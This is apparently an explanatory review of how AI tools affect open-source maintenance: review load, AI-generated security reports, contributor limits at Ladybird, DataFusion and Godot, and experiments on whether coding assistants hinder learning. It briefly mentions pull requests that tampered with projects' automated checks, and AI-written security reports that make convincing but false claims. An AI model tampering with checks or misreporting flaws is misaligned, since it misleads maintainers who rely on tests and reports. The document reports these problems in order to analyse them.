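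The speed advantage was larger for pull requests of average length. In a separate analysis, these merged at a 16% higher rate with Copilot's review, and the advantage shrank by about 2% each time the number of added lines doubled. This makes sense if the tool is good at checking a short piece of code but less good at judging how a long one will affect the rest of the code.

The result for bots comes mostly from programs that follow fixed rules, for example to propose an update whenever a package that the project uses has a new version. It therefore isn't a warning about AI agents, which held only 13 of the 119 bot accounts and sent 1.7% of the pull requests. The comparison is also uneven, because it sets Copilot-reviewed bot pull requests against all pull requests that Copilot had not reviewed, including human ones. Bot pull requests may merge more slowly whether Copilot reviews them or not.

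Xu and colleagues conclude that the tool makes reviewing more efficient but increases the total burden, because it encourages people to submit more contributions. The jump in the first month fits this well. But maintainers chose when to adopt the tool, and those who expected a busy few months had a good reason to adopt it then, so some of the extra work might have arrived anyway.

The study also measured how many pull requests people reviewed and how long these stayed open, but not how many hours the reviewing took. With 10% more pull requests, a maintainer's total hours rise unless the time spent on each one falls by at least about 9%. In the Linux Foundation survey, people who used AI said it cut their review time by more than 40%. If these maintainers had spent 40% less time on each pull request, their total hours would have fallen by about a third (1.10 × 0.60 = 0.66).

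This doesn't refute the study, because people are not very good at estimating how much time a tool saves them, but it does show that counting pull requests is not enough to establish a heavier burden. Maintainers report both that they review faster with AI and that AI-assisted contributions take longer to review. These reports are compatible, because a maintainer may read any given change faster with an assistant's help and still need longer for a long, plausible change that nobody has checked than for a short one by a careful author.

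Contributors could take over some of this work by checking their own changes first. Six in ten surveyed contributors said they reviewed AI-generated code line by line and tested it fully before submitting it. That figure is hard to reconcile with maintainers' complaints, although a small minority could be responsible for most of the slop. People who submit unchecked code are also unlikely to fill in a survey about open source, and even less likely to admit what they do.

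### Security reports

A maintainer can leave a doubtful new feature in the queue for a month. Security reports are harder to put off, because if the report is true, an attacker may already know about the flaw, and they are also harder to dismiss. Suppose somebody reports that a function breaks when it receives a file name longer than 256 characters, and that an attacker could exploit this to take over the computer. To reject the claim, the maintainer has to find every part of the program that uses the function and make sure none of them can pass it a longer name. This might take an afternoon, while an AI model can make up the claim in seconds.

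Some projects run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting real security flaws. Bounties gave experts a reason to look for faults in software they did not own. But once a report takes almost no effort to write, even a poor one is worth sending. If the reward is $1,000 and each report has a 1% chance of being right, the sender earns an average of $10 per report, while the project has to investigate about 99 wrong reports for every right one.

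The project behind cURL, a data-transfer tool, ended its bug bounty in January 2026. Xu and colleagues recount that AI-generated reports had taken up much of its reviewers' attention and produced few usable findings. In April, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said it had "stopped getting AI slop security reports" and was instead getting more and more very good ones, almost all of them written with AI's help, according to Zorz.

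Ending the bounty probably explains some of the drop in bad reports, but it can't explain the rise in good ones, because it removed a reason to send those too. The rise more likely came from more capable models, perhaps together with senders who had learned to check the results. If so, the strain on cURL's maintainers in 2025 came partly from a phase in which models could write a convincing report but could not yet reliably find a flaw.

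A report is therefore best judged by whether it includes evidence that the maintainer can run, not by whether AI helped write it. In the file-name example, a good report would include a short program that makes the current version crash. The maintainer could try it in a couple of minutes instead of searching the whole code to prove that the flaw doesn't exist. AI has made both the report and the program easier to write, so it is reasonable to expect the sender to provide both.

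A crash alone doesn't prove a security hole. The report also has to show how an attacker could exploit the fault. If only the computer's owner can choose the file name, it is an ordinary bug. The maintainer should also run the demonstration on a clean copy of the program. The pull requests that tampered with a project's automated checks show why a sender's own test results are not enough.

Even a correct report creates work, because somebody has to write, test and release a repair before attackers learn of the flaw. The sender can help by reporting the flaw privately and including a tested repair. The Open Source Security Foundation's new guide to using AI for this work, which Slashdot described in November 2026, covers checking and fixing flaws as well as finding them. If people use AI only to find flaws, they could find them faster than small projects can repair them. Two volunteers who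 receive reports of forty real flaws in a week will have to leave most of them unrepaired.

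## Limits on outside contributors and the effect on newcomers

Some maintainers have responded to the growing number of AI-assisted pull requests by limiting who may send one. Open source licences don't oblige a project to consider anyone's changes, so a project can restrict contributions and still be open source.

The clearest case is Ladybird, a new web browser that stopped accepting pull requests from the public in June 2026 and closed the ones already waiting. In *Changing How We Develop Ladybird*, Kling (2026) explains that submitting a substantial change is no longer a reasonable sign of good faith. A browser runs material from the whole internet, so one well-hidden flaw could be enough for an attacker. Ladybird's maintainers use AI every day themselves, and Kling is concerned about who will answer for the code later. Outsiders can still build their own browser from Ladybird's code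 or send bug and security reports, but the project won't review changes they email or publish in their own copies. Kling acknowledges that many maintainers started out by sending changes to projects they cared about.

### The rules projects have adopted

GitHub has made it easier for projects to restrict outside contributions. In February, GitHub (2026) announced that projects could turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, meaning people with permission to change the code directly. On 17 June 2026, it added a cap on how many pull requests each non-collaborator may have open in a project at once. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. Later that month, GitHub extended the collaborators-only option to bug reports, and in August it let organisations apply one cap to all their projects (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*,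 2026). Since 28 October, projects have been able to automatically exempt people whose accounts are old enough or who have had enough changes merged in the project, according to Chiang's *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (2026).

Other projects regulate the use of AI. Apache Wayang's *Guidelines for AI-assisted Contributions* welcome AI tools but require contributors to disclose AI use in their commits and not to submit code they can't explain. Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026) announced much stricter rules for Godot, a free video game engine. Contributors must write all code themselves, with AI limited to minor help such as code completion. Newcomers, whom Godot defines as people with three or fewer merged pull requests, also need permission before adding features or restructuring code.

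First-time contributors to Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, have to ask a maintainer to vouch for them by describing in their own words what they want to change and why. Ghostty automatically closes their pull requests unless a maintainer has approved the request. *Vouch*, the software behind this system, also lets projects read each other's lists of people they have approved or denounced (mitchellh). That would spare trusted contributors from seeking approval again in every project, but one mistaken denunciation could count against a beginner in other projects.

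Outright bans are fairly rare. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) found AI rules for contributors in 245 of GitHub's 2,000 most popular projects and added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations. Of these 281 policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code, 14.9% forbid it and 48.8% require disclosure. The most common measures against slop were closing pull requests aggressively and banning users. The study covers written AI policies, so it could miss a project that only changed its GitHub settings.

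### Apache DataFusion

Apache DataFusion, a component for building databases and other software that queries data, limited newcomers after years of encouraging them. Lamb (2026), one of the project's maintainers, reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that its open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer of 2026 to 500 by mid-October. Between June and October, the number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled. One account opened 12 in under three hours. Every pull request also set off automated tests, which on some days took more than seven hours to start.

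Lamb used to feel he owed every contributor a review. He now thinks most new pull requests come from short prompts to coding agents, with little or no human checking.

In response, DataFusion now limits people without permission to change the code directly to three open pull requests at a time, not counting drafts. It also refuses contributions from agents that work without meaningful human oversight. A script identifies unusually prolific accounts, and maintainers close pull requests from those accounts if questions go unanswered or the replies are clearly an agent's unedited output. Most tests now run on the contributor's GitHub allowance instead of the project's.

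The last change cut the time for tests back to minutes. Lamb also asks for revisions much more often, which has improved some of the code. In one case, a change of more than 1,200 lines shrank to 191 and became easier to understand. But on 1 December the number of open pull requests was still climbing.

This is not surprising, since the cap applies to each person and the number of contributors had grown. With a cap of three, 100 contributors can have 300 pull requests open, and 300 contributors can have 900. The total might have risen even faster without the cap. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* acknowledges that a cap in one project also doesn't stop someone who sends pull requests to hundreds of projects.

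In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) also writes that he no longer gives newcomers' work priority. He used to, because the project needed more people to write code and because teaching them was an investment in the community. Agents now write more code than anyone can review. His review comments often get what look like unedited AI replies within minutes, and he doubts that either side learns much from them. Meanwhile, long-standing contributors wait weeks for a review and larger improvements progress slowly, although he partly blames his own habit of starting too many things at once.

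He now gives priority to people who use DataFusion or have contributed before, to changes that another contributor has approved, and to accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history elsewhere. He admits that this creates a "chicken-and-egg problem" for newcomers, who need a track record to get the attention that would help them build one. But he is confident that motivated people will find a way.

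Newcomers could contribute by reviewing other people's changes. Apache DataFusion's contributor guide still welcomes pull requests from anyone, but it describes reviewing as the project's scarcest resource and suggests that people waiting for a review help with someone else's. A newcomer who reviews carefully learns the code and provides the help the project most needs. But AI can generate a review as easily as a pull request, and Lamb says that maintainers increasingly approve changes based solely on an agent's assessment.

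### Contributing as an apprenticeship

Open source projects have long trained programmers as well as produced software. Many projects label easy tasks "good first issue". A beginner might pick one about a date that appears in the wrong format and send a fix. A maintainer replies that the fix fails for users in another time zone and asks for a test that covers them. The beginner learns something about time zones and how the project writes tests. After a few more changes, she might take on a bug that involves several files, then start reviewing other people's work, and eventually get permission to merge it. At each step, the maintainers also learn how far they can trust her.

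The teaching also rewards the reviewer. The Godot Foundation says that reviewing is tedious, but that reviewers feel they are educating someone who may become a maintainer. If the feedback goes to a machine instead, spending free time on reviews becomes much harder to justify.

*Mentorship, Interrupted* (Xing, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines this in Google Summer of Code, which pays newcomers to work on open source projects with a mentor. The researchers read discussions on the mentors' mailing list and interviewed 15 mentors and administrators. One mentor had selected an applicant with a convincing proposal who turned out not to know how to use Git, the standard tool for recording changes to code. Another asked contributors to explain a change and got an AI-generated answer. Mentors spent more time checking work, and one organisation had withdrawn because it couldn't keep up. But some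 mentors found that AI made it easier to answer questions and coordinate the work. The researchers didn't interview the newcomers, so the study doesn't show how much the newcomers learned.

Newcomers can also get changes merged without receiving much feedback. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that over 67.5% of AI-assisted pull requests came from people with no previous ownership of the project's code. Pull requests written with AI received significantly less feedback than those people wrote alone. Contributors with less ownership also got faster approval and lighter reviews than core members. Some of these changes may have been too simple to need much comment, but a beginner whose change is merged without discussion gains little beyond the merge itself.

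### Contributions made for a CV

Contributing to a project leaves a public record, which attracts people who don't use the project. GitHub shows contributors' pictures on a project's page and each person's daily activity on their profile, and recruiters look at both. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, describes three pull requests from someone with no earlier connection to his project that he knew of, in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had corrected spelling and grammar in the code's comments. The corrections were right and harmless, but the code contained plenty of notes about things that needed fixing, and Neil could see no reason to correct the comments instead, except to appear on the contributor list. He closed all three pull requests without comment, and concedes that this may have been unreasonable.

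In *The Contributor Pledge*, Nesbitt (2026) recalls people fixing typos to add to their activity graphs long before AI assistants could write the fixes. He runs an event that has encouraged people to send pull requests every December since 2012. Assistants removed most of the remaining effort, including the work of finding typos.

But wanting credit is a poor reason to reject a contributor. A student who uses a package every day and wants to repair it may also need a job, and reputation is one reason maintainers keep working. Lamb's preference for people who use the software is a better test, because users can tell whether a change solves a real problem. However, a maintainer usually can't check whether a contributor uses the software.

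### A sincere beginner with a new account

Suppose a student who opened her GitHub account last week finds that a charting package she uses puts February's figures under March. An AI assistant helped her find and fix the faulty line. She has tested the fix and can explain why the old version failed. The next table compares her with someone who submits unchecked AI-written changes from a ten-year-old account.

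| Rule | The student | The careless sender |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of three open pull requests | Unaffected | Can still send three to every project |
| Collaborators only | Can only report the fault | Can only report a fault |
| Mandatory disclosure | Can submit, but may face extra checks | Can submit, and may not admit using AI |
| Ban on AI-written code | Cannot submit if she is honest | Can submit by lying |
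| Vouching | Has to ask first | Has to ask first |
| Priority for older accounts | Waits longer | Moves up the queue |

The ban treats the student worst in comparison with the careless sender, because it depends on contributors being honest about using AI. One mentor in Xing and colleagues' study called it "next to impossible" to be confident that AI wrote something. Disclosure also puts honest contributors at a disadvantage, though a smaller one. A mentor who learned that a contributor had used AI ran extra tests and estimated that the review took 20% to 30% longer. Raskin and colleagues note that Transformers, the library with the most pull requests flagged as slop, doesn't allow generative AI in a first contribution. The student would therefore have to start with something else.

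Maintainers judge pull requests by who sent them because it is quicker than reading the code. Suppose 50 pull requests arrive from new accounts, each takes 20 minutes to read, and five are worth merging. Reading them all takes about 17 hours, or more than three hours per useful change. Ignoring new accounts is then reasonable, though unfair to a student who has one. Raskin and colleagues found 82 flagged pull requests where maintainers gave the author's profile as a reason.

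Profiles are also weak protection against attackers. Chiang points out that the malicious releases in two attacks on open source, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, came from developer accounts that projects already trusted. He argues that restrictions on outsiders reduce the volume of submissions but do not solve the problem of trust.

Judging the code is fairer to the student, and automated tests can do some of the judging. According to Chiang, cURL's maintainers spend no time on a pull request until it has passed 200 automated checks, and pull requests have not been a problem for them. But tests can't show whether anyone wants a change, and Neil's three spelling corrections would have passed them. Simple measurements don't help much either. Hoshikawa, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests*, found that neither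 the size of a newcomer's change nor the length of its description was associated with whether maintainers merged it.

Maintainers can also ask the sender to explain the change. Xing and colleagues favour rules about whether contributors understand their code over rules about who wrote it, because a mentor can check understanding by asking why someone chose a particular solution, and the conversation also teaches the contributor. The student would answer well, but a careless sender could paste in an assistant's explanation. Some mentors therefore have applicants write code while sharing their screen, which is practical for a few applicants to a mentoring programme but not for hundreds of strangers. Ghostty's request for a short written explanation takes less time, since a maintainer can read it before looking at the code, but an assistant could write that too.

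Nesbitt's alternative to vouching is a public pledge to test changes, respect each project's AI rules and be able to explain the code. Newcomers can sign it without knowing anyone, whereas under vouching they need somebody to approve them. But people who submit careless work can sign it just as easily, and the organisers have not yet decided what happens to those who break it.

### What assistants cannot pass on

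Lamb thinks learners lose less than they used to when maintainers ignore them. He argues that assistants have made learning easier than ever, while feedback from overworked maintainers is probably less helpful and slower to arrive. This is convincing for general skills, because an assistant can explain a feature of a programming language at any hour, as many times as the learner asks, though how much people remember afterwards is a separate question.

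It is harder to learn from an assistant when not to make a fix. Different contributors sent DataFusion a series of small fixes to its code for handling queries nested inside other queries. Each fix added a special case for some new query and introduced bugs that produced wrong results. The maintainers stopped accepting these fixes and began working on a general design. An assistant might also have advised against another small fix if somebody had asked whether it was a good idea, but a beginner who asks only for a fix will probably get one. A maintainer who has seen the earlier attempts can reject the idea of another fix.

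An assistant also can't make someone a maintainer. Other people decide whether to give a contributor more responsibility after seeing how she responds to criticism and whether she comes back when her change causes a problem. If she learns alone with an assistant, she may become just as good a programmer without anyone in the project knowing it. Maintainers also lose chances to learn from contributors. Lamb used to pick up new techniques from contributions, and a mentor told Xing and colleagues that debugging with a contributor had helped both of them grow.

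### Whether newcomers still become maintainers

The available studies do not show whether fewer first-time contributors now become maintainers. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) warns that agents could take over the starter tasks that train future maintainers, but does not establish whether the people who do these tasks keep contributing.

The evidence on newcomers' first contributions is discouraging. Hoshikawa and colleagues studied 37 popular GitHub projects from July 2021 to June 2025. The share of issues labelled "good first issue" fell from 0.91% before January 2024 to 0.63% afterwards. Newcomers continued to attempt about 27% of the labelled tasks, but the share of these attempts that maintainers merged fell from 61.9% in the year to June 2023 to 42.2% in the year to June 2025.

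AI is a plausible cause, but the study doesn't establish it. The video downloader yt-dlp used the label much less after introducing spam protections in August 2024, while other projects cut back without any visible explanation. Newcomers didn't flood these tasks with pull requests, sending roughly 300 in the year to June 2023 and 250 in the year to June 2025. Reviewers may have been busy with other pull requests, or the newcomers' changes may have become worse. The study counts anyone new to a project as a newcomer, including experienced programmers. Its data also end before most of the slop arrived and before GitHub introduced its caps.

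*Same Project, Different Start* (2026) compares 2,001 people who joined projects through events such as Google Summer of Code with 2,001 who joined on their own. Most newcomers leave after a single contribution, but 12.1% of those who came through events became core contributors, a significantly higher rate than in the other group. Mentoring programmes choose their participants, so mentoring may not explain the whole difference.

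People who contributed steadily in their first 12 weeks stayed for a median of 13 months, compared with 8 months for those who did most of their work at the start. This may be because committed people contribute more steadily, but the new limits could also make steady contribution harder, since a newcomer who waits six weeks for a first review goes half of those 12 weeks without an answer.

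## Completing a programming task versus learning from it

Lamb's argument that assistants have made learning easier than ever is about access to explanations. But a programmer who brings an assistant a broken program usually wants it fixed, and can use the fix without reading any explanation. Researchers have to test her without the assistant to find out whether she could repair the next program alone.

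People often run together four different outcomes, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

| Outcome | What a study has to measure |
|---|---|
| Performance with help | Results while people have the assistant |
| Performance without help | Results once they no longer have it |
| Failure to acquire a skill | Unaided results of people who learned with the assistant, compared with people who learned without it |
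| Deskilling | Unaided results of people who already had the skill, before and after a long period of relying on the assistant |

A student who hands in a working program written by an agent has shown only that she can perform well with help. A test without the agent that afternoon could show that she learned nothing from the exercise, but not deskilling, the loss of a skill she already had, because nobody loses a skill through an hour of disuse. Most experiments on AI and learning study whether people fail to acquire a skill, though people often cite them as evidence of deskilling.

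### What an error can teach

Trio is a Python library for programs that do several things at once, such as waiting for replies from a hundred websites. In such programs, calling certain functions only prepares them to run. They start when the programmer puts the word "await" in front of the call. Beginners forget the "await", and the program then skips the function and prints a warning that something "was never awaited". Somebody who works out what the warning means has learned how these functions behave, and will probably recognise the problem the next time.

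An assistant puts "await" in the right place from the start, so the program runs and the programmer may not notice the word. Her finished code can be identical to that of someone who struggled for ten minutes, so a teacher or employer who looks only at the code can't tell which of them understands it.

Struggling doesn't always help, though. Spending ten minutes looking for a misspelled variable name teaches very little about Trio. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on what educators call productive failure. That research found that attempting a problem before being taught helps only if a later step draws the attempts together, for example by comparing them. A learner who stays stuck tends to get frustrated and give up.

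### The Trio experiment

The best-known test of this with programmers is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). Shen and Tamkin ran it through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants and so had no commercial reason to want their result.

The 52 participants had used Python for more than a year and had never used Trio. Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, but more than half reported at least seven years of coding experience. Everyone received written instructions, some starter code and a short introduction to the ideas they would need. They then had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. One was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. The other was to fetch a set of records and deal with any that were missing.

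All participants had the instructions and web search. Half, chosen at random, could also use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution to either task on request. Everyone knew that a quiz would follow, but Shen and Tamkin told them to work as fast as they could and paid them all the same.

Participants could not use AI in the quiz, which had 14 questions worth 27 points in total. They had to predict what code would do, find faults in code, and answer questions about concepts, such as what happens to a main task when one of the jobs it started fails. Shen and Tamkin left out questions that required writing code, because a quick search can correct a syntax mistake.

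The group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it 67%. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17.) The difference was 0.738 standard deviations, with p = 0.01. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person without AI did better than about 77% of the people who had it.

People with AI finished in about 23 minutes and people without it in about 25, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. The time limit may hide part of the saving, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished. The group without AI still learned more, even though fewer of them finished.

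The widest gap was in the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score, but the screen recordings suggest a reason for the gap. The typical participant with AI ran into one error during the tasks, compared with three for the typical participant without it. The group without AI also met far more of the errors that come from misunderstanding Trio, like the one about "await", and had to resolve them alone.

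### Asking for code and asking for explanations

Scores within the AI group varied enormously. From the recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of the 26 people with AI into six patterns.

| What participants did | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
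| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking AI to check or repair their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Weighted by group size, the average score was 69% for the 12 people in the top three rows, slightly higher than for the group without AI, and 33% for the 12 in the bottom three rows. These averages suggest but do not establish that an assistant does no harm to people who ask it for explanations.

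The experiment can't establish that, because participants chose how to use the assistant. Someone who already knows a similar library can ask precise conceptual questions and would have done well on the quiz anyway, while someone who is lost may have to keep asking for repairs. As *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out, random assignment allows a causal reading of the average effect of having AI, but the comparison between patterns of use is only descriptive. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people.

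Retyping the assistant's code did not seem to help people learn. The nine who retyped it scored about the same as the nine who pasted it. If effort helps people learn, it is presumably the effort of working out how the code behaves.

### Does it matter if programmers learn less?

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task when AI does it, which he considers obvious, but he disputes that AI didn't save time. He calculates that the AI users were 25% faster when the participants who retyped the assistant's code are excluded. This is a fair point about what a practised user could achieve, but excluding participants based on what they did during the study undoes the random assignment.

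He also argues that engineers are paid to deliver working software, and that learning less per task doesn't mean learning less overall. Someone who learns 75% as much from each task learns more overall if they complete over a third more tasks in the same time (1 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.33).

The Trio results allow a rough check, if quiz scores can stand for learning. The AI group scored 75% as much as the group without AI (50 ÷ 67) and could have completed about 9% more tasks per hour (25 ÷ 23), so it learned about 81% as much per hour. The people who had AI write everything were faster, but scored so much lower that they learned only about 75% as much per hour. With a coding agent that finishes in five minutes, people using AI could learn more per hour than those without it. But this calculation assumes that what people learn from five quick tasks adds up to what they would learn from one slow one. Goedecke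 himself suspects that nothing replaces working through code by hand, and suggests that engineers may have to set aside perhaps a fifth of their time to study it.

If an assistant can explain how Trio works, much of the detail is probably no longer worth knowing. How Trio handles failing jobs is an exception. One unhandled failure can stop the other jobs started alongside it, so a single missing record could keep a program from fetching the rest. A programmer who doesn't know this can ask an assistant, but only if she suspects there is something to ask about.

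### Small samples, old models and agents

The experiment had 52 participants, so the effect could be slight or very large, with a rough 95% interval of 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. An earlier pilot with 20 people also found lower scores with AI, by an even wider margin. The experiment covered a single library, Trio, and the quiz came straight after the tasks. Participants had no need to use Trio again, whereas a programmer at work who didn't understand a library at first might have to learn it within days.

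Goedecke also wonders why the researchers chose GPT-4o when Anthropic had much better models. A better model might have explained Trio more clearly, but it could hardly have made the tasks easier to finish without learning, because GPT-4o could already write both solutions in full.

The more serious objection is that many programmers now use agents, which require less involvement than a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to harm learning more. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with an agent, but it measured whether people understood their own code rather than whether they learned a general skill.

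Fifty-four computer science students had up to 50 minutes to build a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The other half had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines. Afterwards, each student answered 12 questions about their own program, seeing only the extracts included in the questions. They then had 20 minutes to add three features, and this time everyone used the restricted chatbot.

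Students with the agent built better websites and finished sooner, but they did much worse on the questions, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. Some questions asked which functions the program contained, and people naturally remember those better if they typed them. There was no gap on one of the four types of question, which asked how the website would behave if somebody changed a given piece of code. That type may be the most relevant to maintaining software, so the loss of understanding could be narrower than the overall score suggests.

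The students who had used the agent then did slightly better at adding features without it, because they started from a better website, so the agent was the better tool for somebody who just wanted the website. But when Balepur and colleagues compared students whose first websites worked equally well, those who had used the basic chatbot did better. A student who can build an equally good website with only a basic chatbot is probably a stronger programmer, though, and the short background quiz that the researchers used to adjust for ability can't capture all of that difference.

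Students who approved the agent's changes one file at a time answered 78% of the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who accepted changes by sending their next request. But the students who reviewed each file had also done better on the background quiz, and they still scored below the average for students who used the chatbot.

### Trials in mathematics, reading and essay writing

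Experiments outside programming are larger, and their results don't all agree. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some Turkish secondary-school pupils GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. These pupils solved 48% more practice problems than pupils without AI, but scored 17% lower in a later test that everyone took without it. Another group used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers and withheld answers. They solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well in the test as pupils who had practised without AI, so the hints seem to have prevented the harm but not measurably improved what pupils could do by themselves.

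*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 adults recruited online. Participants worked through a series of problems with or without an assistant based on GPT-5. Those who had the assistant lost it without warning for the last three problems.

| Trial | Solved without AI after practising with it | Solved after practising alone | Skipped after practising with AI | Skipped after practising alone |
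|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with AI could qualify by copying answers. The second trial instead used a pretest taken without AI. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that AI makes people give up sooner therefore comes partly from the flawed trial and partly from reading comprehension, where few participants skipped.

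These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and participants faced no penalty for wrong answers. Someone who has just lost a tool that gave instant answers may not feel like doing fractions by hand, but might feel differently the next morning or with an exam coming up.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite. In this trial, 211 undergraduates had 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On an unaided test straight afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. Only about 70% of the students allowed to use AI had used it, so the effect on those who did was presumably larger.

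Two differences may explain why AI helped here and hurt in the Trio experiment. First, these students knew they were there to learn, and their results affected their pay, whereas Shen and Tamkin asked participants to work quickly. Second, students with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching, and the test covered facts and ideas they could get from reading. In mathematics and programming, people learn by solving problems, so a tool that solves the problems for them takes away more of the practice they need.

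How students used AI mattered here too, though they again chose how to use it. Only 9% of the AI users had it do all the writing. Their essays were rated highly, but their advantage was gone a week later when they had to write without AI. If most of the students had worked that way, the average result might have been negative.

### Programming students

In real programming courses, the average effect of AI on unaided exam results appears to be close to zero. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies with 1,069 participants, from schoolchildren to university students. Overall, students with AI scored 0.14 standard deviations higher, which is compatible with no effect. The difference was 0.76 standard deviations when students could also use AI in the exam, and −0.06 (95% interval −0.36 to 0.24)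 when they could not.

That near-zero average is compatible with the Trio result. Individual studies varied widely, and only four of the ten were experiments. Many of the courses also lasted weeks, so their students, unlike the participants in the Trio experiment, had time to make up for lost practice before the exam.

The average also combines very different kinds of assistant. *Less Stress, Better Scores, Same Learning* (Bassner and colleagues, 2026) compared programming students who had an unrestricted assistant, a tutor that was not allowed to write code, or no AI. According to Hou and colleagues, both kinds of AI raised scores on the task, but neither increased how much students learned. This result is more favorable to assistants than the Trio result, especially if students were less stressed, but it will disappoint anyone who expected a restricted tutor to teach more.

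### Deskilling

None of these experiments tests whether experienced programmers lose skills they already had. Liu and colleagues' experiment comes closest, since its participants could already do fractions. Those who used AI mainly for answers scored lower at the end than on their pretest, while the group without AI scored about the same both times. People don't forget fractions in about 15 minutes, so the drop more likely came from a loss of practice or motivation during the session.

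The most cited evidence of deskilling comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at several centres who used AI to help spot polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, during bowel examinations. After the doctors had become used to working with AI, they found polyps in a smaller share of the examinations they did without it than they had before using it. These were specialists doing a task they knew well, so the decline can't be explained by a failure to learn it.

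However, the study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. The task is also unlike most programming. A doctor looks for a small visual sign in a video, many times a week, and may come to wait for the AI to mark it. A programmer who uses an agent may stop writing loops but still read code, plan changes and investigate failures. The closest parallel is probably code review, where someone who expects an AI reviewer to catch mistakes may look less carefully.

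The polyp study makes deskilling among programmers plausible, but it can't show how fast it would happen or which skills would decline. A direct test would measure programmers' unaided debugging before and after a year of heavy agent use, and compare the change with that of similar programmers who used agents less. Programmers whose skills had declined might recover them quickly with practice, but a beginner who never learned to debug has no such skill to recover. This is one reason the work companies give junior programmers matters.

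### Assistants designed for learning

Designers have tried several ways to keep learners thinking for themselves. The simplest is to encourage them to ask for explanations. The patterns in the Trio experiment and the essays support this, but people chose their own approach in both, so trials that assign the approach at random are better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six such trials, in which learners used the same AI tool but some were steered towards using it as a tutor rather than a substitute. In four of the trials, this raised later test scores, by about 0.13 to 0.22 standard deviations in three of them. In one of the other two, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the AI but did not improve their exam scores.

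Habits of using AI can also be taught. In a semester-long randomised trial, *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) found that brief instruction led students in an introductory programming course to write prompts more suited to learning. *AI literacy over tool design* (2026) compared unrestricted AI with an AI coach that gave a limited number of hints, among 33 master's students over seven weeks. In both groups, students who had made their own rules about when to use AI did better, though they may simply have been more disciplined.

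Hints that withhold the answer have a mixed record. They protected pupils' learning in the Turkish trial, but Bassner and colleagues found no advantage over an ordinary assistant. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a British mathematics trial with 165 pupils. Those tutored by a Google model solved 66.2% of new problems on the topics that came next, compared with 60.7% for pupils with human tutors alone. This is encouraging, but Google helped run the trial, which compared AI with human tutors rather than with practising alone.

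An AI tutor that only withholds solutions can teach poorly. *AI Cosmos* (2026), a report by the makers of a learning platform at Tsinghua University, compared three assistants built on the same model. One answered freely, one acted as a teacher and would not give complete solutions, and the third followed the same rule but let students run and repair code inside the lesson. A week later, on two new problems, the groups averaged 62, 50 and 68 points out of 100. These differences could be due to chance, because only 54 of the 140 students recruited finished. On a stricter measure, the number of problems for which students wrote a substantially complete solution, the third group did significantly better than the second (1.11 against 0.50). The third assistant may have helped more because students could try an idea and see it fail.

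Learners also avoid tutors that are too strict. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which half of 885 students switched off an assistant's restrictions when they could, and another in which pupils eventually refused to work with a tutor that only asked questions. In their own design, the tutor asks for an attempt first and then gradually gives more help. When a program has to apply both a discount and a surcharge, for example, the tutor asks which should come first. If the learner makes no progress, it gives a hint, then a contrasting example, and finally the answer to that one decision. Once the learner uses the help, the tutor goes back to asking questions.

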